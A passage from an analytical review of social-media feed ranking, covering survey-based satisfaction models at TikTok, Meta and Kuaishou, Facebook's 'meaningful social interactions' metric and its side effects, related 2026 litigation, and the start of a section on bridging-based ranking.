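This is correct if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. Now suppose that 750 people in each group are satisfied, but dissatisfied occasional users are three times as likely to answer as satisfied ones. Five of the 750 satisfied occasional users answer, and so do five of the 250 dissatisfied ones. The platform receives the same answers as before, so it cannot detect the difference from the answers alone. But the true satisfaction rate is 75%, and weighting has moved the estimate further from it.

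Bakhshi and colleagues used a related method that weights respondents so that their age, region, activity and time on the platform resemble those of everyone who was asked. The remaining differences were below a tenth of a standard deviation. This method has the same weakness, since it can balance only the traits that the platform records.

At TikTok, the correction improved predictions as measured by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For the satisfaction survey, the AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of respondents whom the model considered least willing to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. The test included only people who answered, so it could not check predictions for people who never do. Yu and colleagues add that some people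 may answer at random, which no weighting corrects.

### Predicting the other answers

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a lightweight way to learn from so few answers. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It converts their answers from a five-point scale into yes or no and uses them to train a small extra layer on top of the main ranking model. Most of this layer's inputs are predictions the main model already makes about how a person will respond, and the rest are new features describing users' behaviour and the videos.

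A few thousand survey answers a day can train a small layer to combine existing predictions, but they could not train a large network from scratch. The small layer might learn that a long predicted watch time is a weaker sign of interest when the viewer is unlikely to share the video or follow its creator.

The earlier method inferred interests with hand-written rules. When those rules identified a video as a match, people agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new layer raised this figure to 63.2%, and the share of real matches it found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. More than a third of the videos it picks still don't match the viewer's interests.

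Predictions of survey answers are generally weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only 4% of the variation. Even so, a weak predictor can be useful when there are many candidates. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the video a person would rate highest out of 100 would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Picking the video with the highest predicted rating would give a fifth of that gain, or half a standard deviation.

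Another difficulty in continual training is that viewing records vastly outnumber survey answers and can overwhelm their effect on the model. Kuaishou addresses this by adding a small set of parameters that feeds information about satisfaction to two branches of the model, one that ranks videos and one that predicts survey answers. Errors in predicting answers change only the added parameters and the branch that predicts answers. Errors in predicting viewing behaviour cannot change the added parameters, so viewing data does not overwrite what the model has learned from surveys.

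To bring the ranking into line with the answers, the system also compares pairs of videos, where answers favour $x^+$ over $x^-$. It trains the ranking branch to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the ranking branch's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the satisfaction branch's score, $\beta$ is set to 0.1, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula trains the ranking branch to score the preferred video higher relative to the other, most strongly when the satisfaction branch separates the two videos more clearly than the ranking branch does. Developers of language models use the same method, direct preference optimization, usually with a frozen older model as the reference. Li and colleagues instead use the satisfaction branch, which keeps learning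 from new answers, because a frozen reference would soon be out of date on a video platform.

They checked the questionnaire by comparing answers with behaviour, and found that people engaged more than usual with videos that satisfied them and less than usual with those that did not. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. But the stated reason for asking was that behaviour is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction, and agreement with behaviour cannot show that the answers correct for that noise and bias.

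Facebook has also used negative feedback that users give without being asked, such as clicking the X in a post's corner to hide it. Users give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but the company trained a "dislike model" to predict such feedback. According to a 2022 internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%, ratings for helping people understand political issues by 3.9%, and ratings for leading to useful political discussions by 4.3%. Inflammatory viral content became 8% to 10% less common. The model was not trained to predict the survey answers, so their improvement is good evidence that it picked up something people care about.

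### From predicted answers to a ranking

TikTok adds its predictions to the score that a video gets from likes, follows and other expected responses:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, p(\text{answer}_i) + S_{\text{other}}$$

Its satisfaction model predicts how likely a user is to answer "I don't like it", so this prediction needs a negative weight to lower a video's score. Suppose video A scores 0.100 on other responses and has a 20% chance of a dislike, while video B scores 0.090 and has a 5% chance. With a weight of −0.1, A's score falls to 0.080 and B's to 0.085, so B ranks first.

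The predictions therefore need to be right on average as well as in the right order. TikTok measures this by *calibration*:

$$\frac{\text{average prediction}}{\text{actual rate}} - 1$$

Predicting every dislike 15% too high has the same effect as increasing the weight on dislikes by 15%. At TikTok, predictions that people would call a video sexually inappropriate were about 15% too high on average. Correcting for non-response reduced this to 2%, but the correction worked less well for the people it was meant to help. Among the quarter of respondents least willing to answer, predicted complaints went from 57% too high to 30% too low.

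Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Several workshop participants had found that the same model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics. If a model overestimates how much people will value political videos and underestimates how much they will value cat videos by the same amount, its average prediction will be correct, but the feed will become more political. A platform can find such errors by checking each type of content separately and collecting more survey answers where the model does badly. It has to repeat these checks because new topics and formats appear and creators learn what ranks well.

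After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of respondents who called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Yu and colleagues also found in a live test that correcting for non-response by itself reduced that share by 3.53%. They reweighted survey results from the tests as well as the training data. Without reweighting the test results, a new ranking could seem to improve satisfaction merely by changing who answered.

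Facebook's best-known result with surveys is from 2020, when it included predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?" in its ranking of political content for 15 days. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question isn't about accuracy, so people apparently valued misleading political posts less than their clicks and comments suggested. Fifteen days is too short to learn whether the publishers of those posts would have adapted to the change.

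### A question about coming back

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by item-level surveys improved retention, although several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Meta researchers presented at a 2026 conference on social media, addresses this gap with a survey question designed to predict return visits. The researchers asked viewers how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts.

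The researchers first interviewed eight people in the United States to check that the question made sense. In December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed viewers of a personalized video feed in 18 countries. They gathered 63,708 answers to the new question, 58,872 on whether a video matched the viewer's interests, and 76,263 on whether it was worth their time. They ran each survey separately under the same conditions.

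The three questions measure related things. The researchers averaged each user's answers within types of content and compared the averages across surveys. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about "worth your time" and 0.58 with answers about interests. They were closer to "worth your time" for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interests for celebrities and fashion.

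Next, the researchers tested which answers helped predict whether someone would come back the following day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. They added one survey answer at a time to a baseline model that already used the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, their response to the video, and details of the video. They also looked separately at people with little recorded activity.

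| Added to the baseline | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, little-known users | AUC, little-known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about how likely users were to return made a significant difference. Among users the platform knew little about, the answer "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

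Users' answers probably depend partly on the person rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully say they are very likely to return, even if the video was average. A good video won't change the answer of someone who has already decided to delete the app. The baseline accounts for past habits but not for plans. A ranker can use only the part of the answer that differs between videos.

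To use the answers in ranking, the team trained a simple model to predict whether a given person would answer positively about a given video. The team treated "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of engagement, how often people engage, features of the content, and signs of negative feedback.

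The predicted probability $\hat p$ changes a video's score only when the model is fairly confident:

$$\text{change in score} = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the adjustment. Every video above 0.76 gets the same boost, while the penalty grows as the prediction falls, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. The team chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of positive predictions would be correct, and the lower one so that about 60% of negative predictions would be. At that precision, about 40% of demotions are mistakes.

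A 14-day live test compared feeds with and without the adjustment:

| Measure | Change | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Likes | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
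| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

Bakhshi and colleagues label these changes as both percentages and percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, so percentages make more sense. They also leave out results that were not statistically significant.

The gain in sessions is tiny, about three extra visits per 10,000, and could be as small as 0.4. The fall in complaints is much larger and more certain. People saw fewer videos they objected to, which is an improvement even if it hardly affects how often they come back. The live test did not include rankers trained on the other two questions, so a ranker trained on "worth your time" might have reduced complaints just as much.

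In a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the survey answers as a measure of longer-term intentions. They were more modest in the published version, keeping "long-term user value" in the title but acknowledging that next-day visits and a two-week test do not establish longer-run effects.

### Larger effects on answers than on visits

Kuaishou saw a similar pattern in a recent seven-day test of its questionnaire system in two parts of its service. The share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. A measure of seven-day retention rose by only about 0.04% in both. People also watched for about 0.5% longer and forwarded about 2% more videos.

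Meta tested the interest model for Reels on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta reports that retention improved but gives no figure. It also reports a 5.2% rise in "total user engagement", which is unusually large for this field. The post does not define that measure, so the rise is hard to compare with other results.

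A later refinement to the network behind TikTok's survey model raised retention by 0.01% in a long-term experiment. By comparison, Kuaishou's reward for shorter times between visits increased daily users by 0.2%. Surveys have therefore done far more to reduce what people complain about than to increase how often they visit.

Several of these results may look better than they should because the platform measured success with the same question it had used to train the model. If a new version of Reels raises the share of people who say that videos match their interests, the model has learned to predict that answer, but it may not have made people better off. A stricter test would use a question that played no part in training, as happened with the dislike model, or an outcome such as the spread of misinformation. User-level surveys, which ask about someone's overall experience, could also provide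 an independent check, but few ranking changes shift the answers enough to detect in an ordinary test.

### How engagement gets back in

Surveys add information that clicks do not contain. Bakhshi and colleagues found that clicks, likes and other responses reveal little about how a person answers the question on returning. Yet the model that predicts answers for people who didn't respond to the survey relies heavily on predictions of the same kinds of engagement, as does the Reels layer.

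This matters most for videos that draw people in and then disappoint them. Suppose two cooking videos have the same predicted clicks, watch time and likes, but only one has a recipe that works. Viewers who try the recipes would rate the videos very differently, but if the content features are also alike, the model must predict the same survey answer for both. Surveying more people would only make that prediction a more accurate average of the two. To distinguish the videos, the model needs inputs that reflect the difference, such as what each video shows or how its earlier viewers answered. With fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, however, most videos will have no answers to use.

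Adaptation can widen the gap between predicted and actual satisfaction. If the model treats predicted shares as a sign of satisfaction, offering prizes for sharing a video can raise its predicted satisfaction without making viewers any happier. The platform can detect this with random surveys, because new answers will fall short of the predictions, and retraining will then reduce the weight the model gives to shares. Surveys can correct this drift only as fast as answers arrive, and only if someone checks the kind of video affected.

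Platforms can also end up optimizing for engagement again through the survey questions they choose. Answers to "worth your time" added nothing to predictions of next-day returns, so a company that cared only about retention would drop the question. But using it at Facebook reduced views of political misinformation by 12%. Asking users whether they expect to return has the opposite problem. They may correctly predict that they will return out of a habit they regret, and the platform would then have reason to show them more of the same content.

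Such questions still have practical value. A company is more likely to give survey predictions real weight if they also help its business, and in the live test the question about returning was associated with fewer complaints. That question works best alongside others. If scores for returning rise while scores for time well spent fall, the platform has evidence of an unwelcome habit, which neither visit records nor a single question could provide.

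### Ranking Twitter by what people say they want

Surveys would have limits even if platforms could predict every answer perfectly. In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues ranked posts by people's actual answers, so their results give some idea of these limits.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one. They also described the emotions each post expressed and the emotions it made them feel. If a post was political, they judged its leaning and its hostility toward the other side.

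The posts that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile toward the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the posts Twitter had selected, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

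People wanted to see Twitter's engagement-based selection slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the newest by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a bad one for politics, which fits the platforms' experience that one model does not suit every subject.

The researchers then simulated a third feed. They gave each post a score of 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see posts like it, and kept the ten posts with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

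However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, because people had partly asked not to hear from their opponents. Nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. The simulated feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side.

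Each person in this study had only about 20 posts to choose from, and Twitter had selected half of them for engagement. With thousands of candidates, a feed might have found civil posts from the other side that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study captured only one moment, so it could not show what people would post if stated preferences determined how widely posts spread.

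Milli and colleagues' simulations had only three possible scores, so many posts tied. The first simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers instead ranked tied posts by hostility toward the other side, with the least hostile first, hostile posts became much rarer, and the feed no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. A live system would seldom have exact ties, because it predicts a probability for each answer. To get the same benefit, the platform would have to give hostility its own weight and accept that some people would see fewer of the posts they had asked for.

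## Changing the headline metric: watch time, "time well spent" and meaningful interactions

When platforms use surveys, they usually add a term or two to a value model and leave the rest unchanged. They can also replace the main quantity they try to increase. YouTube did this in 2012, when it moved from clicks toward watch time, as did Facebook in 2018, when it told its staff to increase "meaningful social interactions".

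### From clicks to watch time

Ranking by expected watch time, unlike ranking by clicks, counts what happens after the click:

$$P(\text{click}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{minutes watched} \mid \text{click}]$$

Suppose 100 people see video A's thumbnail, and ten click and watch for an average of half a minute. Another 100 see video B's thumbnail, and four click and watch for an average of six minutes. A scores higher on clicks, but B scores higher on watch time, with a total of 24 minutes compared with A's five.

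Cunningham and colleagues describe YouTube's new objective as a combination of clicks and watch time. YouTube reported that clicks dropped in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Had YouTube judged the change on clicks in a one-week test, it would have rejected it. This is YouTube's own account, given nine years later, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figures from it, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

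Watch time was a better proxy for return visits than YouTube's previous metric, but it gives creators a reason to pad their videos, and it rises when people keep watching something they later regret. YouTube later added likes and survey ratings to its ranker.

Staff from other platforms described a similar pattern at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up. They said responses that take more time or effort tend to be worth more for long-term retention. A long comment is worth more than a short one, a repost with text more than a bare repost, and a reaction more than a like. Facebook's 2018 weights ranked responses in almost exactly this order.

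### A slogan becomes a company goal

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, popularized the phrase "time well spent" in the mid-2010s through a campaign of that name. He argued that apps competed for attention in ways that served companies better than users, and that products should leave people glad of the time they spent on them.

Facebook was moving in the same direction by late 2017. In *Hard Questions* (2017), a post on whether social media is bad for people, the company argued that health and happiness depend heavily on strong relationships, and that it should support those relationships. In January 2018, Zuckerberg took up Harris's phrase "time well spent" and gave product managers a new goal. Their job had been to show users relevant posts, and now it was to get friends and relatives talking to each other more. Zuckerberg warned that time on Facebook and some kinds of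 engagement would probably fall, but said the remaining time would be more valuable.

In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook told investors that it had reduced time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That was about two minutes a day for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. The drop came before the new ranking, so it does not measure the new ranking's effect.

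The company also had a commercial motive. Internal documents leaked to the *Wall Street Journal* showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). Staff feared that users might eventually stop coming. The two motives were compatible as long as more interaction made people's time better spent, and Facebook's new metric depended on that assumption.

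### How the points worked

Facebook called the metric MSI, for meaningful social interactions. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that an internal note set for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

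Hagey and Horwitz put RSVPs at 30 points but otherwise give the same main values. "Significant" meant at least five different words or, for reshares and messages, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were. Metz reports multipliers of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These points measured interactions that had already happened. To rank a post, Facebook had to predict them. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the News Feed would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. In simplified form, the score is the usual value model with the points as weights and a closeness multiplier, $m_k$, added:

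$$S = \sum_k w_k\, m_k\, p_k$$

The full ranking formula had many other terms. One of them, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Suppose 100 people see each of two posts by a friend. One is a photo of a new puppy, and the other is an angry complaint about a plan to close a local street to cars. The response counts are invented, and the example ignores short comments such as "So cute!"

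| Response | Puppy photo | Points | Street complaint | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 25 | 6 (all angry) | 30 |
| Significant comments | 1 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Reshares with text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 26 | 75 | 16 | 185 |

The puppy post drew more responses, and kinder ones, but the complaint about the street scores more than twice as high because people use more than four words when they disagree about it.

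The multipliers help only partly. The complaint would still beat the puppy post, with a score of 92.5, if the responses came from fellow members of a group, but would lose with 55.5 if they came from strangers. Now suppose the system also predicts that the complaint's reshare will earn 300 points further along the chain and, for this example, counts them at a tenth of their value. That adds 30 points, so even with responses from strangers the complaint scores 85.5 and beats the puppy post.

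### Where the weights came from

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to Metz, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how much this encouraged the people who wrote them to post again.

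The second method measures something different from the first. It gives a high value to a comment that provokes someone into writing three more posts, whether or not that person enjoyed the exchange. This suited Facebook's wish for more original posts, but it meant that the points partly measured what kept people posting.

The surveys also showed that many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The weights only partly reflected this, since a reshare with a few words added still earned 30 points. The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz that the researchers did not appear to have asked people about the content of posts or comments, so a sincere condolence and an insult of the same length would count equally.

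Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", since the company had long used likes, comments and shares in ranking. She also said that Facebook ran three tests with different strengths of the new scale before launch.

### Use rose, but well-being did not

The new ranking did much of what the company wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook daily. Facebook researchers wrote in November 2019 that it had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue.

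Reports differ on whether time spent rose or fell. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes a note by the researchers that lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the things that rose. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but neither article gives the figures needed to check.

The effects on users' own assessments were much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If one person in five had given that rating before, this would mean one more person in every 1,000. In other large surveys, the effects on users' satisfaction with the News Feed and on whether it showed people who mattered to them were barely significant or not significant.

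Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a holdout group that had gone six months without it. It found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were of similar size, a survey this large could detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any benefit over six months was probably very small.

This is an example of proxy divergence, because the count of meaningful interactions rose while the well-being it was meant to improve did not. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, since ranking changes of any kind rarely shift broad measures of well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations. The survey detected none of the promised benefit from MSI, but it does not show that MSI made the average user worse off.

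In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. This finding and the small rise in top satisfaction ratings could both be true. If publishers had begun to write angrier posts, the holdout group's feeds would have got worse too, so a comparison with that group would have missed the change.

MSI had predicted return visits at launch, but even that link weakened within about a year. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had given 11 countries a mix of MSI and recommended video. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing MSI no longer increased visits and that better ranking of public content would do more.

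### Publishers and parties adjust

Mosseri's announcement had told publishers that posts that start conversations would rank higher and posts that people didn't react to would lose reach. It also warned that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But a post can start a furious argument without asking anyone to comment.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Videos about news, self-care or animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

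Peretti had an interest in the outcome, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own analysis that November supported part of his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same was true across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The analysis showed only a correlation, and an important story may attract both clicks and angry comments. Its author still warned that some publishers would exploit the pattern in ways that hurt their audience.

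In an April 2019 report on a research trip to Europe, Facebook staff wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the algorithm. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, Stars and Stripes (2021) reports. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

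The people who made these statements had reasons to blame someone else for their own attacks. Outside data are hard to interpret too. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the change, during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Research described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* found a jump in engagement with local Republican groups in the United States, although Democratic groups posted more. This doesn't show whether the Republican groups' posts had changed.

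Still, parties in several countries independently described the same adjustment, and it is the one we would expect given the weights. The MSI case is therefore good evidence that adaptation happened, but it gives almost no basis for estimating the size of the effect, because Facebook had no group of parties or publishers that stayed under the old ranking.

Ordinary users may have adapted as well. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that good ranking gives people little reason to refuse a friend request, since the system will hide that person's dull posts. People then collect friends they hardly know, the employee argued. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, but if the employee was right, the full multiplier for friends was rewarding contact with many people who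 weren't close.

### Taking the weights back

Facebook's data scientists looked for ways to weaken the incentive. They had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019, one of them proposed limiting posts that reach people who neither follow nor know the original author. Tests showed that cutting the downstream prediction for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

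Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of posts. Stepanov wrote that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI began as a proxy for meaningful contact between friends, but in 2020 a predicted fall in it was enough reason to keep a feature that spread falsehoods.

The narrow fix depended on identifying political posts. In a leaked plan for countries at risk of violence, Facebook staff proposed removing the downstream prediction for shares from all posts there, because their software missed too many political ones. They planned to judge the test partly by its effects on MSI and visits.

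Facebook also revised the points it gave to interactions. In late 2019 every reaction emoji still counted the same, even though a laughing emoji under a serious post is an insult in Myanmar. The company later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and, around October 2020, to zero. Staff had considered half a point and asked the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public. The same update stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Another internal note listed by Cameron and colleagues describes how to keep bullying from counting as a meaningful interaction.

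In the example above, cutting the angry reaction to zero lowers the street complaint from 185 points to 155, which is still twice the puppy's score. Most of the remaining points come from comments and reshares. In 2021, Facebook stopped giving political posts any weight for predicted comments and shares. Without those points, the complaint would score 5, or 35 if angry reactions kept their original value. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, said the drawbacks of engagement metrics for subjects like politics outweighed the benefits. User surveys had also prompted the company to show less politics.

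This began a much broader retreat from news. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far larger change than in 2018. The organizations posted no less over those years, and reactions to 21 pages for shops, sports leagues and other non-news subjects rose by 78%. Low-quality outlets, which had averaged about three times as many reactions per post as high-quality ones, lost the most, but high-quality outlets also lost a large part of their audience.

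Facebook made many other changes in those years, such as closing its News tab, so the fall can't be attributed to the comment and share weights alone. After Meta stopped demoting political content in January 2025, reactions to news rose, especially for low-quality outlets. However, the recovery had already begun around the 2024 election, and the data end five weeks after the change. This suggests that the earlier limits had been restraining an incentive that still existed.

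### Facebook's defence and the critics' reading

Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, defends the change. It says that research inside and outside the company had shown that contact with friends and family is better for people's well-being, and that Facebook kept refining the metric. It also says that seeing more of friends and family means seeing more of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. According to the memo, polarization in the United States began to rise decades before social media, it has fallen in some countries where social media are popular, and divisive posts also circulate on messaging apps without ranking.

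These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division. The company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding. National trends in polarization are irrelevant to that claim. People also share such material on messaging apps, which don't rank posts, but this doesn't show how much more of it they produce when ranking rewards it.

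The leaked documents suggest that Facebook had mixed motives. It wanted to reverse a decline in activity and also believed that passive viewing was bad for people. In a training video, one employee cited both an "ethical duty" and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them. Critics tend to argue instead that the company chose engagement over people's welfare while claiming the opposite. According to one memo, users found posts by close friends more trustworthy and meaningful, before the effects of weighting comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

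Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warns that reporters have been naive about the role staff posts play inside Facebook. An employee's note may record a settled finding or one person's argument, so the survey with a holdout group and the record of Zuckerberg's 2020 decision deserve more weight than the many notes in which employees expressed alarm.

The decision about downstream predictions is harder to defend than the original launch. Facebook (2021) told the US Senate in writing that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. In Stepanov's case, the team proposed a change that reduced problematic content but might also reduce engagement, and Zuckerberg would not accept much loss of engagement.

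### Time-spent goals since then

Time spent continued to appear in Meta's internal documents. In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified at a Los Angeles trial over claims that Instagram and YouTube deliberately addict minors. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rises from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, a 15% increase, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Lanier also produced a 2016 email in which Zuckerberg aimed for a 12% increase in time spent over three years, Good Morning America (2026) reports.

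Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company had once set such goals, and said he had later told teams to focus on usefulness and value. Fortune (2026) describes the newer figures as an aim to actively increase daily time, while the Daily Journal describes them as projections. A company can stop setting teams targets for time spent and still forecast it, use it to judge launches and rank by it. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, for instance, lists the average time people have spent watching a video among its ranking signals.

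In court, Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, assuming that people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people also do more of what they are addicted to. Zuckerberg said that could be true but did not think it applied here. As with return visits, usage data alone cannot show who is right. In 2018 Facebook had measured well-being separately and found that daily use could rise without well-being improving.

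In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle state governments' claims that it had designed features to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the total at roughly $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. According to the California Attorney General, the main settlement came eight days into a federal trial and needed a judge's approval. The trial had not reached a verdict on the states' claims.

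The terms limit use directly and leave Meta free to choose what it optimizes. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and an independent auditor. Only a parent can lift the limit or the block. Two hours is more than twice the daily average in Meta's milestones, so the limit will mostly affect heavy users.

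Young users will also be able to choose a non-personalized feed, but it won't be the default. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

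## Bridging-based ranking and its use in Community Notes

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. A post that one political camp loves and the other hates therefore scores low, even if it draws many comments. Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions, by contrast, could reward a post for starting a furious argument.

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. The Ash Center's policy brief *Bridging-Based Ranking* argues that platforms should make bridging the default. According to the brief, engagement ranking rewards division, and newest-first feeds reward whoever posts most.

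Bridging differs from majority approval because a majority can come from one side. On a network where 80% of users lean left, a post can get 80% approval without any conservative liking it. Bridging also differs from showing people opposing views. If a platform puts a conservative's attack on liberals into a liberal's feed, the liberal may come to dislike conservatives more. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that breaking up echo chambers can increase polarization. A bridging system would instead look for a conservative's post that other liberals had liked.

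### Measuring approval across a divide

If a platform knows which group each person belongs to, it can compare approval rates between groups. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans like one post, while 60% of each like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post ranks higher on average approval, by 65% to 60%. Multiplying the two rates instead ranks the second post higher, by 0.36 to 0.33. Researchers have used the same idea to rank Twitter accounts by whether members of both parties liked their tweets. Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan, doesn't need party labels because it groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments.

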